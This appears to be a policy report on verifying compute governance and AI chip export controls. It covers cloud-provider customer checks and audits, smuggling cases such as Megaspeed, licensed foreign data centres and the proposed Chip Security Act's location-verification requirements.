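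"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size is small by current standards and, at 40% utilisation, would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

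Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, so a provider cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer across several of its own linked sites. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

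A limit on capacity is easier to verify than a limit on operations because the verifier does not need to know how hard the chips worked. It multiplies the number of chips available to these customers by each chip's rating. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that selects products for an online shop or posts for a social network. A customer could claim this exemption and train a language model on the same chips, and its bill would look the same.

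Congress is considering a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control law to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill, and Tang reported in mid-November that the House had passed it, but it was not yet law. The bill could still matter because the new November rule controls shipments to data centres abroad, and so does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that are already in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on that customer.

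### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Providers' ordinary business records contain much of the evidence these rules call for.

| Record | How it supports a report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership papers | Name the customer and its parent company | Whether the papers are genuine or the customer is a front |
| Billing and payment | Show who paid and how much | Who used the chips, and any internal use that nobody paid for |
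| IP addresses | Suggest where the users are | Their real location, if they connect through another country |
| Number and type of chips | Give the total capacity, which is what the November rule limits | What the chips computed |
| Duration | Gives the maximum possible operations when combined with the number of chips | How much of that maximum the customer used |
| Network use | Suggests whether the chips worked together on one job or served many outside users | Which model or data the customer used |

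Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably use such records to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute used, although customers may try to disguise their work. But without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot check what kind of data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

Even the compute estimate can be inconclusive. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the chip's 16-bit peak speed. At a typical 40% utilisation, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order. With the faster 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. The bill would be the same in both cases, so the provider would have to ask the customer or measure the chips to find out which format was used.

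The same records are much more useful for ruling customers out. Even at full speed in the 8-bit format, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 14 million chip-hours on H100s. A provider can rule out every customer that rented less than this without knowing anything about its work, though it could miss a customer that also rented chips elsewhere. Only a handful of customers would remain, each with a bill in the tens of millions of dollars or more, and checking them more closely would cost little relative to those bills.

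### Testing whether the checks take place

To check whether a provider's staff follow its written programme, an auditor can start by taking a sample of customers and repeating the identity checks using independent sources. The auditor should draw the sample from the billing system, because a customer that nobody checked may be missing from the compliance department's files.

A purely random sample would consist almost entirely of small customers, though. If a provider has 100,000 accounts and 40 of them rent more than 760 chips, a sample of 300 will probably include none of the 40. The auditor should examine all 40 and use the random sample to judge how well the provider handles the rest, including whether it has split a large customer's account into several small ones.

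For large customers, the hardest task is finding the real owner. Under the 25% test in the 2024 proposal, four foreign investors could each own 24% of a company without any of them counting as a beneficial owner, unless one exercised substantial control. An auditor would follow each shareholding up to the people or parent company at the top and compare the result with company registers, such as Britain's public register of the people who control companies. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners, so for these companies the auditor may have only the customer's own documents. In such cases, payments can help identify the owner. If a new company with no products or staff spends $50 million on chips, the auditor can ask what the provider did to find out where the money came from.

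Test accounts show how staff behave when they do not know anyone is checking. The auditor applies for an account with missing papers, or through a shell company with a concealed foreign owner, and records whether the provider notices. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this approach for *Global Shell Games* (2012), posing as customers in emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents, although international standards require such checks.

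This method works best for accounts that anyone can open online. Posing as a customer for 20,000 chips would be much harder, because the provider would negotiate the contract in person and expect a large deposit. Testers would also need legal permission to use false details.

The auditor can also check bills against reports. For every customer whose chip-hours or capacity exceeded the limit, there should be either a report or a written reason for not filing one. Falsifying the bills would be risky for the provider, since its accounts and taxes also depend on them. But the provider's own AI laboratory may use its chips without being billed, and some developers pay with credits from an investor. For these users, the auditor needs records from the software that assigns chips to jobs. Finally, the auditor can compare all recorded chip-hours, including internal use, with the total that the provider's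 chips could supply.

### How independent testing works in banks

US banks have faced a similar duty for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. It also requires an independent audit to test whether the bank's programme works. Regulators' guidance gives 12 to 18 months as a typical interval between tests. An outside firm or the bank's own audit department can do the testing, provided the testers do not run the programme themselves. They report to the board of directors. The testers sample customer files and transactions, check that the monitoring software receives all the data it should, and look for late or missing reports. Government examiners then review the testers' work and run their own tests.

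TD Bank's case shows that testing can find problems without getting them fixed. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. From January 2018 to April 2024 it had failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. According to the Justice Department, its internal auditors and its regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. Senior executives kept to a policy of holding costs flat, and neither the auditors, the regulators nor the board made them spend the money to fix the monitoring.

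An outside tester can also give in to the client that pays it. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined the consultancy PwC $25 million for weakening a report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's dealings with sanctioned countries. PwC had removed a warning at the bank's request before the report went to regulators.

It is less clear how much crime the whole system prevents. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances. His estimate relies on rough guesses about the amount of criminal money and does not isolate the effect of independent testing. Still, it suggests that banks can complete a great many customer checks while most of the people the checks are meant to stop get round them.

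Cloud regulators could copy the duty to test while avoiding these two failures. The auditor could send its full findings to the regulator and the provider at the same time, which would make it harder for the provider to soften or ignore them. The regulator could also choose the auditor and set deadlines for repairs. Cloud checks have an advantage over bank checks because a cloud provider has few customers large enough to train a frontier model, while a bank must find suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones.

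### Large clouds, small rental firms and resellers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the cloud market (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). They have compliance departments and detailed records, and a fine or an export ban could damage businesses worth far more than any one customer's contract. But they have a conflict of interest over the biggest AI developers, because they run their own AI laboratories and, as Heim and colleagues note, have partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues also argue that a provider's internal use should count like any other, so that it cannot avoid the rules by not calling itself a customer.

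Small GPU rental firms have fewer staff, and the fixed cost of a compliance programme takes a larger share of their revenue. The Government Accountability Office found the same pattern in a 2020 study of eleven US banks, where compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. A small rental firm may also depend on one or two customers, so refusing a suspicious one could put it out of business. But an auditor can check all of such a firm's large customers in a few days.

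Resellers are harder to check because the provider's records show the reseller as the customer and may not name the companies it serves. The 2024 proposal would have treated American resellers as providers and let them adopt the programme of the company whose services they resold. It would have required foreign resellers to have their own programmes and made the American provider responsible for ensuring that they did. A reseller earns money on each sale and owns few or no chips to lose, so it has the weakest incentive to turn a customer away. An auditor should compare the chip-hours the reseller bought with those it assigned to named users, and investigate any difference.

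A customer can also spread its use over several providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. Detecting this would require providers to report to a common body, using the same unit of compute and the same identifier for all companies with the same parent. They would also have to report amounts well below the legal threshold. If providers only had to report customers using at least 5 million chip-hours, a customer that needs 14 million could rent 1.4 million from each of ten providers and none of them would report it.

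Providers would be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists, and exchanging them directly could raise antitrust problems. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 offers two models from banking. One section lets the Treasury send banks a suspect's name and require them to search their records. Another protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions with each other. The first would suit a regulator that already suspects a company. To find customers that nobody suspects, a cloud regulator would also need regular reports from which it could add up each customer's total compute use.

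### Constitutional objections

Lu argues that compute monitoring could violate the US Constitution if it extends to customers' data. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing people to speak. The strength of these objections depends on what information the government wants.

Under the third-party doctrine, information about a customer's identity, payments and chip use gets little protection, because the customer has knowingly given it to the provider. Lu thinks encrypted code and training data are different, because a customer that encrypts them has acted to keep them private. The large providers also offer confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the provider's staff cannot read. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption does not create a constitutional right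 to privacy, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not a private company acting for its own reasons. Lu compares cloud providers with online platforms that find images of child abuse. Federal law requires platforms to report the images they find but not to search for them, and several appeals courts have therefore treated their searches as private. By this reasoning, the 2024 proposal would probably have been lawful because it required providers to report only what they knew. A duty to inspect customers' training data could turn providers into agents of the government. Without such a duty, however, compliance is harder to verify, because an auditor can hardly fault a provider for missing something it did not have to look for.

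Lu argues that forcing a provider to build a decryption tool would be compelled speech under the First Amendment, because software code can count as expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Lu thinks requiring providers to disclose routine compute figures is probably permissible. A duty to give subjective assessments is more open to legal challenge, which is another reason to prefer a numerical threshold to the 2024 proposal's test of whether a model could assist cyberattacks.

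The main reply to these objections is that a regulator can learn a great deal from metadata, the records about a customer's use that do not include its content. Checking the November rule's capacity limit, for instance, requires only the customer's identity and a count of its chips. The law does limit access to some metadata. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location because they reveal so much about a person's life. A company's monthly chip-hours reveal far less, but it might be harder to argue that second-by-second readings from its chips need no warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a police demand for their guest registers before complying. A law on cloud audits would probably need a similar procedure.

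The Fourth Amendment objection is weaker for the foreign customers that the US rules have targeted so far. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad when the owner had no substantial connection to the United States. The objection would matter more if Congress adopted the proposal by Heim and colleagues to include domestic customers that use compute at the frontier.

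Providers cannot answer some questions from metadata, such as whether a customer is really running an exempt recommender system. Confidential computing may help, even though it also prevents the provider from inspecting the workload. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it ran, which the customer could show to a verifier without revealing its data. Heim and colleagues think providers may be able to offer proofs of this kind after further research. A regulator could require such a proof before granting the exemption. Customers would then supply the evidence themselves, and the provider would not have to search their data or write decryption software.

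## Chip sellers and the foreign data centres they supply

The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when someone ships chips to a data centre, so it works only if sellers find out whom the data centre will serve. Most US export rules for AI chips depend on sellers in the same way. A chip usually changes hands several times, and each company that passes it on must check the next one. The Bureau of Industry and Security must then determine whether the companies made these checks and whether the chips reached the place named in the paperwork.

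### From the designer to the end user

Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. These rules still apply after the chip's first sale. If a distributor in Singapore sells an American-designed server to a company in Malaysia, the distributor is a re-exporter under US law and may need a licence. Even a sale between two companies in the same foreign country can require one.

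The checks begin before a chip is made. NVIDIA designs its chips, but a foundry, usually TSMC, manufactures them. In 2024 analysts found a part made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC could not legally supply. Another Chinese designer had apparently ordered the part. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. They can overcome the presumption if the Bureau has approved the designer, the designer meets criteria for authorisation, or an approved packaging company is involved. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

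After manufacture, the chip passes to companies that know less and less about its design and more about its buyer.

| Company | What it has to find out | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry or packaging company | Whether the chip is a restricted type and who designed it | Whether the designer is a front for someone else |
| Chip designer | Who its direct customers are and whether there are warning signs about later buyers | The end user, if a server maker or distributor handles the sale |
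| Server maker | Where the servers are going and who will run them | Resale after delivery |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer's identity, owners and purpose | Who is behind a newly formed buyer |
| Data centre | Who its customers are and where their parent companies are based | What the customers compute |

Chip designers often do not sell directly to end users. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. No company in the chain is responsible for confirming that the chip reached its end user. A seller must not ignore warning signs, but if its customer's paperwork is in order and nothing looks suspicious, it has usually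 done what the law expects.

Prosecutors' complaints suggest what should raise suspicion. Morrison Foerster's examples include buyers with no history in the industry, shipping agents listed as the final users of the goods, and payments from companies not named in the order. One California exporter was founded 20 days after the licence requirement for the chips it sold was introduced.

### How the Bureau looks for violations

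The Bureau's investigators start with documents. They can compare the buyer, end user and quantity named in a licence application with trade records. But many AI chips are made in Taiwan and built into servers elsewhere in Asia, so a server can go from factory to smuggler without crossing the US border or appearing in its customs data. If the sale did not need a licence, investigators also have no application to check.

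Tips from employees, competitors and intelligence agencies can fill some of these gaps. Companies also report their own violations, usually in return for a lower penalty. These reports help find honest mistakes, such as a misclassified product. Someone who has deliberately sent chips to China is unlikely to report it, although a server maker that discovers it has been cheated may report its customer.

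An end-use check is the Bureau's most direct test. Officers visit a company before licensing to see whether the business is genuine, or after shipment to see whether the goods are there. Some officers are based at US embassies, and others fly in for a series of visits. The result holds only for that day, since the owner can move the servers afterwards. Still, the checks do catch people. The California exporter failed one in Singapore, and prosecutors cited the failure when they charged its operators in 2025.

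Officers need the host government's permission to visit. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if the government withholds permission and 60 days pass without a check, the Bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for others to sell to that company. After another 60 days the Bureau can move the company to the Entity List, and sellers then need a licence to supply it. The policy discourages delay and does not require proof that anything is missing.

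Once investigators suspect a violation, they have stronger powers over companies under US jurisdiction. They can subpoena records, order companies to preserve documents, interview staff and sometimes copy whole computer systems. The Justice Department takes over when there is evidence of a deliberate crime.

### Staff, checks and budget

In 2025 the Bureau had about 600 employees to administer controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In fiscal 2023 it received nearly 40,000 licence applications and carried out about 1,500 end-use checks across all controlled goods, or roughly one check for every 25 applications. Many of the goods it controls can go to most countries without an application. For several years a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which investigators now suspect smugglers sent billions of dollars' worth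 of chips.

Congress increased the Bureau's budget by 23% in fiscal 2026, from $191 million to about $235 million, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even that amount would not give the Bureau enough resources for its work, partly because its technology is out of date. Hiring and training inspectors who can tell a working server from a convincing replica would also take time.

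### The cases that came to light

In March 2026, US prosecutors brought the largest criminal case so far, charging three men with ties to Super Micro, the server maker in the case of the replica servers. They allege that the men sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, knowing that many would go on to China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That is about twice the Bureau's annual budget.

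The case is troubling for verification because a customer check, a delivery record and a site visit could all have shown no problem. The paperwork named a real buyer, the buyer took delivery, and inspectors visited. According to the indictment, the defendants had prepared for the inspectors.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that six investigations since January 2025 had involved seventeen defendants and alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. One of the earlier cases, Operation Gatekeeper, involved at least $160 million of chips that the defendants allegedly exported or tried to export under false labels and product descriptions.

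Researchers outside government have found smaller quantities in public records. For *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

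The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, so Kondi's two counts together come to roughly 500. Kondi treats these figures as a minimum because they include only chips named in a document, which leaves out any that smugglers relabelled. The report is more useful for showing that anyone with access to trade data can find violations that the sellers and the Bureau had not stopped than for its totals.

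### Estimating what nobody has seen

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be 900 times the number in Kondi's records, and enough to build one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The figure of 450,000 smuggled chips is an estimate. Researchers start with the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, which together set a minimum. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much smuggling went undetected, and the result depends heavily on this step. For example, 100,000 chips in known schemes would imply a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggling had been detected, but a million if only a tenth had. Feldgoise acknowledges that researchers do not know which is closer to the truth.

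In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The $2.5 billion server case makes the bottom of that range look too low. That sum would buy about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, although the servers' price also covers other parts and some of the servers may never have gone to China.

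These estimates are good enough to show that smuggling is a serious problem but too rough to show whether enforcement is working. Smuggling could halve from one year to the next and the change would still be well within the margin of error. A rise in prosecutions would also be ambiguous, because it could mean more smuggling or better detection.

A regulator could do better by counting chips than by modelling smugglers. It would add up every chip that designers and server makers sold to each data centre, then subtract those that inspectors found working there. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls for investigators to collect the sales information from NVIDIA and all its customers. Counting the chips at each data centre requires visits or a reliable way of locating chips remotely.

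### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how much a seller's check can miss or overlook. Kondi reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that press investigations identified it as the largest importer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

McGuire, citing The New York Times, describes how Megaspeed got started. In October 2023 the US extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that NVIDIA certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company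 Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought chips without a licence, because it was formally a Singaporean company.

The Commerce Department says it opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, NVIDIA added Megaspeed to its list of companies not to sell to. The same month, the Bureau's agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The government has not published what they found. Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other NVIDIA customers, so a refusal by one seller in a long supply chain may not stop a company from getting chips.

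Accounts of what happened next conflict. The New York Times reported that the Commerce inquiry stopped suddenly, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). In *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), CBS News reported insiders' claims that the department's leaders had obstructed smuggling cases. According to the joint statement, however, the Justice Department took the lead after the June visit and the criminal investigation continues. If the insiders are right, extra inspectors would not have helped.

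In November 2026 the Bureau added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the Bureau cited a significant risk of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. The Bureau can therefore cut off a suspicious company before it can prove a violation. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with the inspections and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips. The census could do much to show whether chips are missing if the firm compared it with the sellers' delivery records and tested the machines, but the firm may not be fully independent because Megaspeed is paying for the work.

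Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the law. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes his answers as evasive. They also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which raises the question of how independent NVIDIA's check of Megaspeed was.

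In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. This describes only what the company believed, and a company that did little to check its customers could truthfully say the same. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. NVIDIA has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new posts, set up a board committee on export controls, and released software to help detect smuggled chips. It has not published how many of its chips are missing.

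### Data centres with a licence

Governments can demand more of a foreign data centre when its chips need a licence, because they can attach conditions to the licence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that a working group of specialists thought it "quite doable" to limit exports to approved locations and screened users and to require data centres to allow audits of their compliance. Several arrangements have tried versions of this.

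The Bureau's validated end-user programme for data centres, announced in September 2024, would have let approved sites receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their customers, their physical and computer security, and their dealings with countries of concern. Once approved, they would send the Bureau regular reports on their chips and customers and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The US would also seek assurances from the host government. As designed, this was the most complete arrangement of the group because it combined reports with a right to inspect. But the Bureau had not publicly named any approved data centre by January 2025, when it replaced the programme with a broader scheme that it never enforced.

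Microsoft's agreement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, relies more on the companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two signed a binding assurance agreement developed with the US and Emirati governments. It covers security, export controls and customer checks. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore be enforcing the terms against a company it partly owns and whose board includes Smith.

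The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies must report or whether US officials may enter the data centres. Press reports said a licence granted in late 2024 for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates barred access by people working for Chinese organisations. When Microsoft announced further licences in 2025, it attributed them to its work on meeting the government's security conditions, but it did not include an inspection report with the announcement.

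In November 2025 the Commerce Department went further and authorised direct sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. The department said that both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements and that the Bureau would monitor them, but it did not publish the requirements.

| Arrangement | What someone must report | Who may inspect | Publicly known checks |
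|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user programme, 2024 | Chips received and customers served | US officials, on site | None, and no publicly named participants |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Terms not public | Terms not public | Microsoft's own statements |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Unspecified security and compliance information | The Bureau monitors, but its inspection rights are not public | No published results |
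| H200 sales to China, 2026 | The buyer's security procedures and certain remote users | A US laboratory tests chips before export | No published checks of use in China |
| Exempt US-headquartered users in five countries, 2026 | Details of the transaction, from the exporter | The Bureau, through ordinary end-use checks | Too recent for results |

The last arrangement in the table comes from the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster explain that exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence. If the buyer or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the exporter only has to report the transaction. American cloud companies can therefore expand in these countries without waiting for a licence. The exemption also gives other companies a reason to fake a US parent, so the Bureau should check the corporate papers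 behind these reports as well as the chips.

There is some justification for keeping the terms confidential, since a published security plan could help an intruder and companies do not want competitors to know their capacity. The Bureau could still publish how many sites it visited, how many chips it tried to find and how many it could not find. Without these figures, nobody outside government can tell whether an arrangement works or has simply not been tested.

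### What the host country knows

A host government may know little about the chips on its territory. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or the company's Malaysian affiliate and was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new US rules without knowing who imported the chips. He had asked the US for a list.

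The US may not have a complete list of Malaysian buyers. Until 19 November, chip sales to most Malaysian companies needed no licence, so the Bureau had no applications for those sales from which to compile one. NVIDIA, the server makers and the distributors each held part of the information. The Bureau will learn more from new licence applications, but US law generally requires it to keep their contents confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. It could make an exception for a customs service trying to enforce American rules.

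A host government may help to find smuggled chips but refuse to let American officials decide which customers its data centres serve. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with the blacklisted companies. But its prime minister also said that he would not accept US conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

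Checking compliance is much harder in China. The H200 licences require buyers to restrict resale and document later users, but Tang and Tran expect these conditions to be very difficult to audit. Chips can be moved after import, and it is hard to separate commercial from military users when the government encourages the two to work together. US officials also need the Chinese government's agreement to visit. If it refuses, they can cut off future sales, but the buyer may already have the chips it wanted.

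### Chains of subsidiaries

Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered companies headquartered in China even when they take delivery elsewhere. The Bureau confirmed this in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). A seller therefore has to trace its customer's ownership to the ultimate owner, often through countries where company registers do not name owners. Megaspeed changed ownership around the time the requirement took effect.

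Listed companies can use new subsidiaries to avoid the Entity List's restrictions. A rule of September 2025 extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the option of extending the suspension. While the rule is suspended, the Bureau has to list subsidiaries by name, and a listed company can form new ones faster than officials can find them.

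Even the headquarters test does not cover sales inside the United States. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms in the United States. A seller could check Aivres thoroughly, establish exactly who owns it and still complete the sale. Aivres was reportedly one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

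### What sellers stand to lose

Sellers profit from the sales their own checks might block. The maximum civil fine for a large export violation is twice the value of the transaction. A company that keeps 75% of the price as gross profit, roughly NVIDIA's margin, would expect to lose money on an illegal sale only if its chance of receiving the maximum fine were above 37.5%. For a distributor with a 10% margin, the threshold would be 5%.

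This calculation leaves out prison sentences, the loss of export rights and damage to a company's reputation, all of which matter more to NVIDIA than to a shell company that can close before anyone fines it. A chip designer also has less reason to supply a suspicious customer when demand exceeds supply, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. The incentive to ignore warning signs is stronger when chips are plentiful, or for a salesperson whose bonus depends on one particular customer.

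A seller also has reason not to investigate, because if it finds a problem, it loses the sale and may have to explain earlier ones. Wilful blindness is no defence, but prosecutors still have to show what the company's staff were aware of. McGuire concludes that the hearings illustrated the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. The Bureau still needs these companies because they hold most of the sales records.

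### Checks of users and uses that could start soon

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose checks that exporters could introduce within about a year. To check users, sellers would use software to search company filings and other public records for customers' links to restricted organisations. The Bureau could make this a condition of export, and its staff or outside auditors could repeat the search.

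In Megaspeed's case, software could have flagged a new parent company, a change of ownership days before certification and very little money for a business of its kind. None of these facts proves diversion, and many legitimate start-ups would trigger the same warnings, but they would justify asking who was financing the purchases before shipping anything. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check screens buyers before a sale and cannot monitor them afterwards. A seller would have to repeat it before each delivery to notice a later change of owner.

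To check how a customer plans to use the chips, the seller would compare the customer's stated purpose with its actual line of business. An order for thousands of AI chips from a property company, for example, would be suspicious. In 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy chips for China. Avellar and Grunewald think the comparison can help a seller confirm that a declared use fits the customer's business. But it does little against a front company that describes itself as a cloud provider, because cloud providers have an obvious use for any number of chips.

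Checking the electricity supply is a more demanding test. The Bureau's guidance of May 2025 lists inadequate infrastructure as a warning sign, and Morrison Foerster advise sellers to confirm independently that a data centre has enough power, cooling and space. A 20,000-chip cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. A customer with a 5-megawatt connection could therefore run at most 4,000 such chips, and a seller should ask where the rest of a 20,000-chip order will go. The customer can produce false plans, but the local grid operator knows how large the connection is. This check can expose an order that is too big for the site, but it can't detect chips being diverted from a site that could have used them all.

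Morrison Foerster also suggest that contracts include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. A seller with audit rights could inspect a customer in a country that would not admit American officials. These terms bind only the companies that sign them, so each reseller would have to impose them on the next buyer.

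## Confirming where a chip is

An end-use check confirms a chip's location only on the day of the visit. Location verification would let a verifier repeat the check remotely, as often as it likes. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of showing that the chips have not gone to a forbidden location.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

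The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that backs the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

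A mechanism can be software, hardware, firmware (the basic software built into a device) or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. The Commerce Department could choose just one. If it chose only attestations, it would get little more than the paperwork that smugglers already know how to produce.

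The committee's text is slower than the original bill:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

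The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, had already extended the first of these deadlines to a year. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry led to the extension. Under the March text, a bill signed in December 2026 would bring in basic mechanisms by December 2027, but stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once they have had a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. A company would therefore have to account for a chip that stops responding, even without evidence that it went to China.

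The text also allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record every exported chip's location and end user. Rehman would make this record compulsory, with good reason. Without a list of the chips that should respond, the Bureau cannot identify the ones that never did. Shao (2026) argues in a New York University law journal note that the bill's language is ambiguous and its enforcement provisions are too weak, so it could fail to stop smuggling while harming the US chip industry.

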